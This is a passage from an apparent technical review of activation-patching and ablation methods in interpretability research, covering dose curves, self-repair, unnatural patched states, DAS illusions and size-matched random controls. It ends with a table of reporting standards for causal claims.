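The doses in each ablation row of the table add up to 1, as they do whenever both prompts of a pair receive the same replacement value. The average dose over a pair is therefore 0.5 under both zero and mean ablation. If the output changed linearly with dose, with the same slope for both prompts, the two methods would have the same average effect. When they disagree on a balanced set of pairs, the response must be curved or the slopes must differ between the prompts. This reasoning doesn't apply to a study that tests only one kind of prompt, because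 the average dose can then differ between the two methods.

### A dose curve in four models

To measure a whole curve, Ahmad and colleagues asked four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether short factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the claimed fact. For each model, they kept the pairs in which the model classified both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs. They measured the output as the average logit of the right verdict words ("true", "True" and so on) minus that of the wrong ones.

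In each model, a core of one or two MLP neurons strongly supports the verdict. The table gives the sum of the output measure for the true and the false statement as the core is moved towards its value on the partner statement, and beyond it.

| Model | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (one neuron) | +7.8 | +3.7 | −1.4 | −6.8 | −12.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it (two neurons) | +9.5 | +4.4 | −2.3 | −5.6 | −7.1 |
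| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (two neurons) | +18.8 | +8.5 | −4.7 | −15.8 | −23.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 (two neurons) | +11.6 | +5.0 | −3.9 | −10.5 | −15.9 |

A full swap removes 53% to 57% of the models' preference for the right verdict. That is a lot for one or two neurons, but the models still favor the right verdict on average. The preference reverses only between t = 1 and t = 2, so a researcher who counted changed answers could judge the core unimportant at t = 1 and decisive at t = 2.

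The effect at t = 1 also does not reliably predict the effect at larger doses. Multiplying it by four underestimates the size of the effect at t = 4 for Llama (−8.7 predicted, −12.3 measured) and overestimates it for Gemma (−11.0 predicted, −7.1 measured). In all four models, moving from t = 1 to t = 2 has a larger effect than moving from t = 0 to t = 1.

### The dose is upstream and the sign change is downstream

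Ahmad and colleagues were mainly interested in how later parts of the network respond when the core changes. They examined 81 downstream directions. Most were single MLP neurons, and the rest were channels or learned combinations of channels in attention heads and MLPs. They used the model's weights to choose directions that each raise or lower the logits of words related to truth or falsity.

Each run uses two patches. The first moves the core to dose t. The second replaces the downstream direction's value with its value on the partner prompt, where the core has moved equally far the opposite way. The direction's contribution is how much the second patch lowers the preference for the right verdict. The direction supports that verdict if its contribution is positive and opposes it if negative. Only the core's dose varies, and the second patch never moves the downstream direction past its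 value in the partner run.

Between t = 0 and t = 1, the contributions approximately follow a straight line, which the researchers call an affine law:

contribution = own + γ × (1 − 2t)

At the midpoint, t = 0.5, both prompts have the same core value, so the downstream direction gets no information from the core about which statement is true. The remaining contribution, *own*, comes from other routes through the network. The coefficient γ measures how strongly the direction responds to the core. Directions with a positive γ are relays, which pass on the core's signal, and those with a negative γ are counterweights, which oppose it.

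Neuron 13033 in layer 27 of Qwen, for example, has an own contribution of −1.79 and a γ of −1.16. The line gives −2.95 in the clean run, −1.79 at the midpoint and −0.63 after a full swap, so the neuron's effect against the verdict shrinks as the core moves.

Such a contribution becomes positive at a large enough dose. The table shows the example that the researchers highlight in each model, again summed over the two statements. They estimated the doses where the contribution crosses zero by interpolating between measured doses.

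| Model | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 4 | Changes sign at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | −2.14 | +1.09 | +3.94 | 0.71 |
| Llama | −0.10 | +0.04 | +0.25 | 0.73 |
| Mistral | −1.52 | +0.07 | +3.17 | 0.96 |
| Qwen | −5.74 | −1.01 | +8.73 | 1.14 |

Three of the four crossings therefore lie between the core's natural values on the two prompts, while Qwen's requires an overshoot. But across the wider set of directions in Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, 32 contributions with a reliable γ change sign only beyond a full swap, compared with 8 at or below it. In Llama, all the sign changes occur below a full swap, but the contributions are tiny compared with a total preference of 7.8.

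A neuron's contribution can change sign even though the neuron is still doing the same thing. Past the midpoint, the core of a true statement carries more of the signal for "false" than for "true". A counterweight, which pushes against the core's signal, then pushes towards "true", the right answer. If it had no other source of information, its contribution would cross zero at t = 0.5. Qwen's neuron crosses much later because it also opposes the verdict through other routes, and the core has to move further to outweigh them.

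### How well does the line fit?

Of the 81 directions, 68 have a γ reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Ahmad and colleagues describe these 68 as following the affine law, but they tested only whether the slope is zero, not whether the response is a straight line. A line fits some of the 68 poorly, at least when the same line, with a single value of *own*, is used for both true and false statements. The mix of counterweights and relays also depends on how the researchers chose the directions, so it may not hold for downstream components in general.

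The researchers tested the shape separately. They fitted each line at t = 0, 0.5 and 1, then predicted the contributions at t = 0.25 and 0.75 before measuring them. The held-out R² was between 0.65 and 0.91 in the four models, and the median error was 9% of a direction's range. This accuracy required separate values of *own* for true and false statements. With a single value, the predictions for Mistral were worse than guessing each direction's average (R² = −0.41).

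These held-out doses lie between the fitted ones, so almost any smooth curve would predict them well. The straight line's total squared error, scaled by measurement noise, was 7,501. Joining the nearest measured points reduced it to 1,929, and a quadratic curve reduced it to 1,188. The responses are measurably curved, but the line is still a useful approximation because allowing for the curvature changed γ by at most about 2.5% in a typical direction.

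Beyond a full swap (t = 1), the linear approximation is inaccurate for most directions. For Qwen's neuron 13033, it underestimates the average effect per statement at t = 2 (+1.7 predicted, +3.1 measured) and overestimates it at t = 4 (+6.3 predicted, +4.4 measured). A coefficient estimated between t = 0 and t = 1 is therefore unreliable for predicting the effect of a strong overshoot.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small by dosing name movers 9.6 and 9.9 together. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights. The strongest by far was negative name mover 10.7, with a γ of −0.89. Two others barely responded, and head 11.10 had a clearly curved response. When the researchers moved head 10.7 along with the name movers, head 11.10's response became almost straight, with R² rising from 0.41 to 0.97. Head 11.10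 had been reacting to 10.7 as well as to the name movers. The shape of a dose curve can therefore depend on which other components are left free to respond.

### Two accounts of self-repair

When researchers ablate a component, later components often make up for part of the loss, as the backup name movers do. This is called self-repair. In 2024, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda studied it by ablating single attention heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They found that the repair was incomplete, varied greatly from prompt to prompt, and sometimes overshot the original effect.

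Rushing and Nanda identified two contributing causes of self-repair. The first is normalisation. A model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before computing the logits, so removing a large component can increase the effect of the remaining components on the logits. The second, which they called anti-erasure, involves a small number of neurons that normally counteract an earlier head and do so less when that head is removed. They thought it unlikely that self-repair had a single explanation.

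Ahmad and colleagues argue that the opposition is already present in the clean run and that ablation only weakens it. For instance, moving Qwen's core to the midpoint raises neuron 13033's contribution from −2.95 to −1.79. A researcher who saw only those two measurements might conclude that the neuron was compensating for the ablation, but it still opposes the verdict and responds to the core in the same proportion as before. The variation between prompts would then come partly from the uncontrolled size of the intervention, since a random donor moves the core by a different amount each time.

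Rushing and Nanda had already found neurons whose effect weakens when an upstream head is deleted. The dose curve adds evidence that such neurons respond gradually rather than switching on when a signal falls below some level. Deletion alone can't distinguish these possibilities because it tests only one altered state.

Normalisation is harder to rule out. Ahmad and colleagues measured it in three of their models and found that it explained at most 4.5% of the change in the featured neurons' contributions. Normalisation also can't explain the changes of sign, because it rescales everything by a positive number. But their intervention replaces the core's signal with an opposite one, which is also larger at high doses, whereas deletion can shrink the residual stream. They accept that deletion studies need a separate check for normalisation, so their result does not contradict the earlier one.

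The GPT-2 results support the idea of released opposition for some heads. According to the fitted lines, a full swap of the two name movers should raise head 10.7's contribution by about 1.8 and head 11.2's by about 0.25. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured rises of about 1.5 and 0.6 after noising all three name movers. The prompts and interventions differ, so only the direction and rough size are comparable. Backup heads 10.1 and 10.6 showed no reliable response to the dose.

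The evidence doesn't show that this is the only explanation. The new experiments cover one true/false task and one circuit in GPT-2, and they don't rerun the ablations on ordinary text that produced the noisy results. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that a component could be inactive in the clean run and switch on only after an ablation, and their findings don't rule out such a component outside the cases they tested.

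### Choosing the least harmful value

Ablation can damage a model both by removing the information that a component carries and by giving later layers a value that they handle badly. Suppose a neuron's value always lies between 8 and 12, and later layers depend only on whether it is above 5. The neuron's variation then carries no useful information, but zero ablation moves the value below the threshold and could ruin the output. For a pair with the values 10 and 11, zero ablation has doses of −10 and 11.

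Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson proposed *optimal ablation* in 2024 to reduce this second kind of damage. Their method overwrites the component with the constant that gives the ablated model the lowest average loss. In the example, any constant above 5 would minimize the loss, and the neuron's measured importance would be zero. Optimal ablation therefore measures how well the model can perform when the component must have the same value on every prompt.

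Optimal ablation doesn't settle which dose is correct. Many constants can be equally good, as they are here, and the best one may change with the prompts or the loss. The definition doesn't require the constant to be a value that the component would naturally take. A constant can remove the difference between two prompts but cannot reverse it as a full swap does. Optimal ablation and patching therefore measure different things and can give different results for the same component.

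### When a patch creates a state the model never produces

Keeping the dose between 0 and 1 does not guarantee a natural state either. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show this with a circle. Suppose the natural states are all the points within a distance of 1 from the centre, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so never occurs naturally, although each of its coordinates has a natural value. They prove that swapping coordinates exhaustively will produce such combinations unless the natural states fill a box aligned with the coordinate axes. Ahmad and colleagues' range of natural doses refers to the core's own values, so it has the same limitation.

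Unnatural states are often harmless. If the next layer's weights cancel the change, for example, it has no effect after that layer. But an unnatural state can be a problem if the patch activates a part of the network that plays no role on real inputs.

Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which this happens. The state has four numbers, h₁ to h₄, which feed three hidden units. Each unit outputs zero if its input is negative, a rule called ReLU:

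unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers A if the three units add up to more than zero, and B otherwise. There are only four natural states.

| Natural state (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
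| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |

Unit 3 outputs zero on every natural state. A common way to turn B into A is to add the difference between the average A state and the average B state, which here is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). Units 1 and 2 remain at zero, but unit 3 rises to 0.5, so the network outputs A. The patch appears to succeed, but only through a unit that the network never uses to recognise a natural A.

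Multiplying the added vector by a dose t and varying t shows where this begins. The paper gives the results at t = 1, and the other rows follow from the same formulas.

| Dose | First B state: total score | of which unit 3 | Second B state: total score | of which unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In the first B state, unit 3 starts to respond at t = 2/3. In the second it starts at t = 4/3, and smaller doses change the answer through unit 1, which is active on a natural A. The dose at which a patch stops testing the ordinary mechanism therefore depends on the prompt, and the total score rises too smoothly to show where this happens. To detect the change in this network, a researcher would have to record which units are active and compare them with the units active on natural inputs.

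One proposed safeguard is to pull the patched state back to the nearest average of natural A states. When Grant and colleagues do this, unit 3 becomes inactive and the network no longer outputs A, which they take as confirmation that the original effect came from the unnatural state. This test is less decisive than it looks, because the network doesn't classify even the average itself as A. That average is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the midpoint of the two A states, and the network gives it a score of zero. The same correction would also cancel the effect on the second B state, which came through unit 1. An average of natural states can itself be unnatural, including the average used in mean ablation.

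An unnatural patch may also leave the answer unchanged on the prompts a researcher tests but change it on others. Grant and colleagues extend their network with a third answer, C, and a context signal that promotes it. After the patch, the network outputs C once this signal exceeds 0.75, a level that would not produce C on natural inputs, so tests with a weaker signal would miss the problem.

These networks were constructed, so they show what can happen but not how often it does. Grant and colleagues found that three common intervention methods moved the states of trained models away from their natural distribution, but they stress that this alone doesn't invalidate the methods' conclusions. When they trained interventions to stay closer to natural states in a synthetic classification task, the measured distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy rose only from 99.7% to 99.9%. High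 accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the patched states are natural.

### When part of a state has a larger effect than the whole

Many researchers now patch a learned direction instead of individual channels. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains this direction so that swapping only the part of the state along it makes the model give the other prompt's answer. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda warned that this can create an illusion. The learned direction can combine two parts, one that differs between prompts but has no effect on the output, and a *dormant* one that affects the output but normally never varies.

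A state of two numbers, (x, y), is enough to reproduce the problem. Let x be 1 when some concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and let y always be 0. Later layers ignore x and output y. A researcher patches from a prompt with the concept into one without it.

| Part of the state swapped | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Only the direction (1, 1) | (0, 1) | +1 |
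| Only the direction (1, −1) | (0, −1) | −1 |
| The whole state | (1, 0) | 0 |

Swapping the component along (1, 1) changes the output, even though the model does not use the concept. The difference in x determines how far the patch moves the state, and part of that movement changes y. The patch moves the state less than the whole-state swap does (1.41 compared with 2) but has a larger effect, so limiting the displacement norm would not have prevented the illusion.

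Makelov and colleagues reported cases like this on the IOI task and in factual recall. In a reply published in 2024, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disputed the interpretation, arguing that the definition of an illusion is so broad that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it, and that the cases found in practice were artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The arithmetic of the two-number example holds either way. The two groups disagree about whether a mixture of active and dormant parts is enough to reject a direction found in a real model.

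*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a test that doesn't require settling this. The test compares the learned direction with a swap of the whole state at the same place, which involves no training. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that when curvature is negligible, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts move the output in the opposite direction, as in the table, where effects of +1 and −1 add up to 0.

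The parts that counteract the effect need not be dormant. Two directions could both vary on natural inputs and have effects of +3 and −2, for a combined effect of +1. Patching only the first would then produce three times the effect of patching the whole state, without activating anything unusual. An effect larger than the whole-state effect is therefore not proof of a hidden pathway, nor is it evidence that the direction isolates the concept more cleanly.

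Such excesses are common in published work. On the CausalGym benchmark, the median score of DAS is two to three times that of swapping the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace much of this to the training objective. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy. This loss keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable, so training favours ever larger effects. In an example with film reviews, they patched the final state of Qwen2.5-0.5B, from which the model computes its logits. Swapping this whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the prompt, but patching along the learned direction had three times that effect. Across six small models, this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8.

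They then changed only the objective, training the direction to match the effect of replacing the prompt instead of exceeding it. Across fourteen models, the learned effect fell from far above the effect of replacing the prompt to close to it. This is strong evidence that most of the excess came from the objective.

In earlier layers, DAS with cross-entropy had a larger effect than swapping the whole state at most of the places tested, including some where the whole-state swap had no significant effect. A map of DAS effects could therefore mark a place as important even though swapping the whole state there does not measurably change the answer.

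## How can the effect of the chosen channels be told from that of any equally large change?

Many ranking rules, including activation change and attribution patching, tend to rank channels higher when their values change a lot. Patching the top ten channels therefore usually changes the network's activations more than patching ten typical ones. Part of the effect may come from the size of this change alone, because almost any large enough disturbance lowers a network's accuracy, whatever the disturbed channels normally do.

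Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, switched off single sparse-autoencoder features and measured how far this moved the activations. The median displacement norm was 3.60 for the least often active tenth of features and 14.76 for the most often active tenth. Comparing rare features with common ones therefore also means comparing small interventions with ones about four times as large.

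### Three ways to allow for size

| Method | What it holds equal | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets of equal number | The number of components, K | Does the chosen set matter more than K components picked blindly? |
| Random directions of equal displacement norm | The place and length of the change | Given how far the activations move, does it matter which way? |
| Effect divided by displacement norm | Nothing during the run; the division adjusts the result afterwards | How much effect does a unit of movement have on average? |

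The first two methods use matched random controls. Random sets matched only on the number of channels can differ in how far they move the activations, so a set of channels with large changes can have a larger effect just because it moves them further. For the random-direction control, the researcher draws a random vector, rescales it to the length of the real displacement and adds it at the same place. Dividing the effect by the distance needs no extra runs, but it relies on an assumption about how the effect grows with distance.

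Suppose a full swap moves channel P much further than channel Q, and swapping P also has a larger effect on the logit difference. The larger effect could be due to the size of the change rather than the choice of channel.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Distance moved by a full swap | 10 | 2 |
| Effect of a full swap | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Effect per unit of distance | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Effect of moving 2 units, if the response is a straight line | 0.4 | 0.8 |
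| Effect of moving 2 units, if P's response levels off early | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Dividing by the norm ranks Q ahead of P. This is fair if each channel's effect grows in proportion to the distance it moves, because Q then has twice the effect of P when both move 2 units. But if P has most of its effect within the first 2 units and then levels off, P is stronger at equal distance, and the division has reversed a correct ranking. If effects grow more steeply with distance, division wrongly favours the channels that move furthest. Measuring the effect of a partial swap of P, at a dose of 0.2, would settle which channel is stronger at equal distance.

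The right way to adjust for the size of a change also depends on the output measure. Many studies of features use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. Zero is its minimum, so its slope there is zero and it grows roughly with the square of a small displacement. Doubling a small displacement therefore roughly quadruples the KL divergence and doubles the KL divergence per unit of norm. For small changes, dividing by the squared norm would be fairer.

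### The same features, with opposite conclusions

In the main example, Noël tested whether the rarest tenth of features in a trained dictionary (the full set of features that one sparse autoencoder learns) affect the model's output more than features that are active about as often in an untrained, random dictionary. Noël switched off each feature by subtracting its contribution from the residual stream, then computed the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after. The comparison used 40 trained and 35 random features and took the median of all pairwise trained-to-random ratios of KL divergence, so a median above 1 means the trained features usually had the larger effect.

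| Measure | Ratio | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.683 | 0.459 to 0.961 | 0.039 |
| KL divergence per unit of displacement norm | 1.687 | 1.171 to 2.498 | 0.011 |

Both intervals exclude 1, so a researcher using either measure alone could report a significant result. The two results would contradict each other, even though they came from the same features, control and model runs.

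The two ratios also give a rough check on how much the per-norm result depends on assuming a straight-line response. Dividing one by the other suggests that switching off the trained features moved the activations only about 0.4 times as far as switching off the random ones. If the KL divergence grows as a power of distance, the trained features have the stronger effect at equal distance whenever that power is above roughly 0.4. Both a straight line, with a power of 1, and the small-change rule, with a power of 2, meet this condition. The direction of the per-norm result therefore seems more reliable than its size, although the estimate is rough because medians of ratios do not divide exactly.

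With only 75 features, this is modest evidence about rare features in particular. Larger samples of 240 features from the whole dictionary gave per-norm ratios of 2.1 and 2.3 in favour of two trained dictionaries, with intervals well above 1. Once Noël allowed for distance, how often a feature was active no longer predicted its effect, so researchers who skipped this correction could have mistaken a difference in intervention size for an effect of rarity.

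### The dictionary chooses where the effect is measured

A feature is usually active at many tokens, so researchers have to choose where to switch it off and measure the effect. They usually choose the token where the feature is most active. But the activations come from the dictionary, so the same feature can be measured at different tokens when researchers use different dictionaries.

To test how much this matters, Noël trained six dictionaries for each of two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B. All six started from the same random values, so a given feature began as the same direction in each. They differed only in choices such as the learning rate, the sparsity or the order of the training data. On 384 text sequences, any two dictionaries gave the same token for only 13.9% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 11.3% in Gemma-3-1B. Choosing at random from the tokens where each feature was active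 would have given 3.5% in Gemma-2-2B. The problem also appears in dictionaries that Google trained and released. When Noël matched similar features across six of these, agreement ranged from 30% to 48% per pair of dictionaries. Even features with almost identical directions agreed only 52% to 60% of the time in the two pairs examined closely.

Noël then estimated how much of the variance in the measured effects came from disagreement between dictionaries about particular features, which a reader would normally attribute to the dictionaries themselves. When each dictionary used its own tokens, this disagreement made up 7.6% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B and 11.9% in Gemma-3-1B. Measuring all six dictionaries at shared tokens reduced it to 0.0% and 2.4%. A different rule for choosing the shared tokens gave 0.0% and 6.3%, so the correction is less complete in Gemma-3-1B. These figures cover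 only features active at a common token in all six dictionaries, which were 55% of those evaluated in one model and 35% in the other.

A much larger part of the variance lies between tokens within a single dictionary. On a smaller set of texts, the spread among a feature's top tokens accounted for 67.4% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B. Using the same token for two dictionaries would make them comparable, but it would still reveal little about a feature's typical effect. More text does not solve the problem either. As the evaluation text grew sixteenfold, agreement on the top token fell from 18.1% to 10.0%, probably because a longer text offers more candidate tokens.

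Noël also checked five papers from 2023 to 2026 that switch off single features and report the size of the effect. None reported dividing the effect by the displacement norm. None reported a rule for choosing the token either, although one described a single hand-picked token. The audit covers only what the papers state, so some of the studies may have used controls that the papers do not describe.

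Patching between two aligned prompts avoids part of this problem, because the prompts fix the positions in advance. Researchers must still choose which output tokens to score, and that choice can also reverse a conclusion. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, disturbed early or late layers and compared the loss of accuracy on maths solutions and encyclopedia articles. In Qwen2.5-7B, the contrast was +0.025, which seemed to show that early layers matter more for maths. When they left out whitespace tokens, which are more common in the maths solutions, the contrast became −0.025. The sign also reversed in the other two models they analysed fully.

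### Equal strength has several meanings

Matching two interventions for strength requires choosing how to measure strength. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, examined this choice using pairs of sentences that call for different words, such as "is" and "are". They patched a fixed group of 6 or 12 features in two ways, once with the feature values that the sparse autoencoder assigns and once with values refitted by least squares. They then rescaled the second patch to match the strength of the first and measured the remaining gap between their effects on the logit difference.

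They compared several definitions of strength. *Total norm* is the length of the whole patch across all token positions, and *positionwise norm* matches the length at each position separately. *KL matching* rescales the patch until it changes the model's output probabilities as much as the reference does.

On 304 new inputs to Llama-3.1-8B, the mean gap was 0.181 after matching the total norm and 0.021 after KL matching. The difference is small but changed some answers. The reference patch made the model prefer the other sentence's answer in 175 cases. The patch with equal total norm did not do so in 11 of these, and did in one case where the reference patch had not. The KL-matched patch agreed with the reference every time.

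In a smaller test, with 24 inputs that call for "himself" or "herself", the order of the matching methods was different. Positionwise matching left the smallest gap (0.012), followed by KL matching (0.047) and total norm (0.085). The two kinds of patch pointed in nearly the same direction but spread their length differently over the tokens, which a single scaling factor cannot correct. This order is only suggestive because the test had so few inputs and no confidence interval.

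The gaps after KL matching are also small partly because the output probabilities include those of the two answer words, so equalising the overall changes tends to make the effects on those words more alike. When Zhang and colleagues left the answer words out of the KL calculation, matching still brought the patches closer together than no rescaling did on subject–verb agreement, but it moved them further apart on the gender task. They present KL matching as a way to diagnose the remaining disagreement between patches. It would be a poor test of whether an effect comes from size alone, because it equalises part of the outcome under study. The reference patch is only one way of reading the features, so agreement with it is not evidence that either patch is right.

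### The same change with its channels shuffled

A more direct control keeps the real displacement but shuffles its values among the channels. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) applies this control to image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba blocks, which process the parts of an image in sequence. Kousar and Zia removed one block at a time by replacing its output with an average, then repeated the test after randomly permuting the channels of the resulting displacement. This shuffled control, or size-matched null, has exactly the same norm as the real displacement and enters at the same place. If it does as much damage as the real removal, we can infer little from the damage about what the block computed.

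Every test used 50,000 images and averaged over ten permutations per block. The table compares the smallest MambaVision model with two attention-only classifiers. The content share is the typical difference between real and shuffled damage as a fraction of the typical real damage, corrected for noise. It is 0 if shuffling reproduces the real damage in every block.

| Model | Mean accuracy lost per block (percentage points) | Blocks where real and shuffled damage differ | Content share |
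|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 1 of 12 | 0.20 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 8 of 12 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 7 of 12 | 0.91 |

Averaged over the blocks of MambaVision-T, the damage from real removal and from the shuffled control differed by −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. In DeiT-Small, real removal was up to 4.2 points worse than the control, so the test can detect an effect of content. But removal did so little damage in MambaVision-T that a large difference was not possible there. Relative to damage, the difference in MambaVision-T is about the same as in Swin-T, and only DeiT-Small is a clear outlier.

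Kousar and Zia also show why dividing by the norm is risky when components are in different places. Two of MambaVision's blocks had displacements of about the same size relative to the residual stream, but disturbing one lowered performance by 0.58 points and disturbing the other by only 0.08. Division would make the first block look about seven times as important, but shuffled displacements showed much the same difference in sensitivity. Unlike division, a control at the same place accounts for this difference.

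Removing several blocks together gave a different result from the single-block tests. Removing all six attention blocks of MambaVision-T lowered performance by 20.6 points. Shuffled displacements in the same six blocks lowered it by 4.2 points when each block had its own permutation. The drop was 7.8 points when all the blocks at the same stage of the network shared one permutation, which preserves how their displacements line up. The group therefore carries a good deal of content that the single-block tests missed, and a claim about a set needs controls that disturb the whole set.

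### Chosen sets that beat their controls

In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) compared chosen neurons with random sets of the same size in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming. For each of 16 Python constructs, such as `try` or `lambda`, Wilam selected the 5% of MLP neurons (7,373) that responded most strongly to it, relative to each neuron's usual variation. Setting these neurons to zero raised the model's prediction loss more than zeroing the same number of random neurons did. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token, measured in nats, and an increase of 1 nat divides that probability by about 2.7.

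| Training so far (billion tokens) | Median excess loss over the average of 200 random sets | Constructs above that average |
|---|---|---|
| 4.19 | 0.06 nats | 12 of 16 |
| 83.9 | 0.25 nats | 14 of 16 |
| 2,034 | 0.40 nats | 14 of 16 |

The largest excess was 5.95 nats, for `try`. These results show that the chosen neurons matter more than an equal number of random ones, but the reason is unclear because zeroing the chosen neurons may also have moved the activations further.

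Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, controlled for the size of the change. They tested five language models on four sets of questions and looked for features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it first wrote out its reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, removing these shared features from the direct run lowered the probability of the model's answer by 0.92 on an easy science test and 0.64 on a logic test, averaged over layers. As a control, they removed other features active in the direct run, chosen to match the displacement norm. This had an effect close to 0, so the size of the change cannot explain the drops.

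The advantage was smaller for some models and tasks, with an average drop of only 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics. Removing an equal number of the most active features had a slightly larger effect than removing the shared ones. The shared features therefore matter much more than others at equal distance, but ranking features by activation would have found a set at least as effective.

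Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for an image model in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*. They added noise to the features on the highest-ranked paths towards abstract labels such as "angry". At one of the stronger noise settings, disturbing half of the ranked contribution raised the loss by more than 2 nats, which makes the right label about seven times less probable. A matched random control had effects several orders of magnitude smaller.

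### How many random draws are enough?

A single random permutation can be misleading. In the largest MambaVision model, one permutation made three blocks appear to have content effects of 0.12 to 0.14 points. After ten permutations, the effects were between 0.00 and 0.09 points, and none was significant. The apparent content effect in the first block of Swin-T was 1.65 points with one permutation and 0.32 with ten. The standard deviation across permutations for that block was 1.32 points, so even an average of ten has a standard error of about 0.4.

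The number of random draws needed depends on the claim. Averaging ten may be enough to estimate the typical effect of a random change if the draws agree closely. To claim that a chosen set is exceptional, researchers should compare it with the whole spread of random results. If its effect is larger than those of all m random sets, the p-value is 1/(m + 1), the smallest possible with m draws. That is 0.05 with 19 draws, 0.01 with 99 and about 0.005 with 200. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small at an overall level of 0.05, with a Bonferroni correction, would take about 2,900 draws per head.

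Comparing ranks is also safer than comparing with the average when the random sets' effects are skewed. A few of Wilam's random sets did far more damage than the rest, so a chosen set's effect can differ clearly from the random average and still be well within the range of random results.

In a long ranking, some neurons can score highly by chance, and more draws do not correct for this. To check for it, Wilam randomly relabelled the prompts that did and did not use a construct in its normal role, then recomputed the neurons' responses. For the 31 constructs tested, the real response was typically 10.7 times the 95th percentile of the relabelled ones. This result supports the selection of neurons, whereas the random ablations test whether the selected neurons affect the output.

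### Are random directions too weak a comparison?

A random direction may be too weak a control. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction. If the output responds linearly, a random step typically has about 1/√4096, or 1/64, of the effect of an equally long step in the most effective direction. Differences between real prompts probably lie more often in directions that later layers use, so many of them could have a larger effect than a random change of the same size, including differences unrelated to the behaviour under study.

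Random changes can also do more damage than the real removal. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, real removal lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, while the shuffled control lowered it by 10.1. Kousar and Zia point out that shuffling can put large values into channels that are normally small, which may disrupt later layers. With a control this harsh, a block that matters could seem to have no special effect. To check for this in MambaVision, they instead flipped the signs of random channels, which leaves each channel's magnitude unchanged, and the overall result was the same. These tests covered whole blocks in image classifiers, so they don't show how strongly language models respond to random directions.

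For many claims, a change that the network could plausibly produce is a fairer comparison than a random direction. Researchers can remove other active features with the same total norm, as Wang and colleagues did, or add the difference between two unrelated prompts, rescaled to that norm. A larger effect than a random direction has shows that the network is sensitive to the chosen change, but a larger effect than these natural changes have is better evidence that the chosen channels are specifically involved in the behaviour.

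Natural controls also need rescaling. When Kousar and Zia replaced a block's output with its output on another image, it did significantly more damage than replacing it with the average output in 7 of MambaVision-T's 12 blocks. The extra damage may come from the size of the change rather than the other image's content, because the difference between two images' outputs is typically about 1.4 times as large as the difference between one output and the average.

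## What must a study report before its patching results support a causal claim?

Papers often draw conclusions that go beyond what a patching experiment measures, for example that a few neurons compute whether a statement is true. The further a conclusion goes beyond the measurement, the more a study has to report.

### Five claims and the evidence for them

The table lists five claims from weakest to strongest. Each one also needs the evidence in the rows above it.

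| Claim | What to report | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| This patch changed the output | The prompts, the patched channels and their number (K), the dose, displacement norm, direction of copying, replacement value, token position and output measure | An exact patched run, and a check that patching a run with its own values changes nothing |
| Patching this set has a positive (or negative) average effect | The ranking rule, the prompts used for ranking, the prompts used for testing, and the population they represent | An interval for the unclipped effect that excludes zero, on prompts that played no part in choosing the set |
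| These channels matter more than others | The method of drawing control sets, their number and their displacement norms | A larger effect than that of sets with the same K and of changes with the same norm at the same position, with a correction if the study tested several sets |
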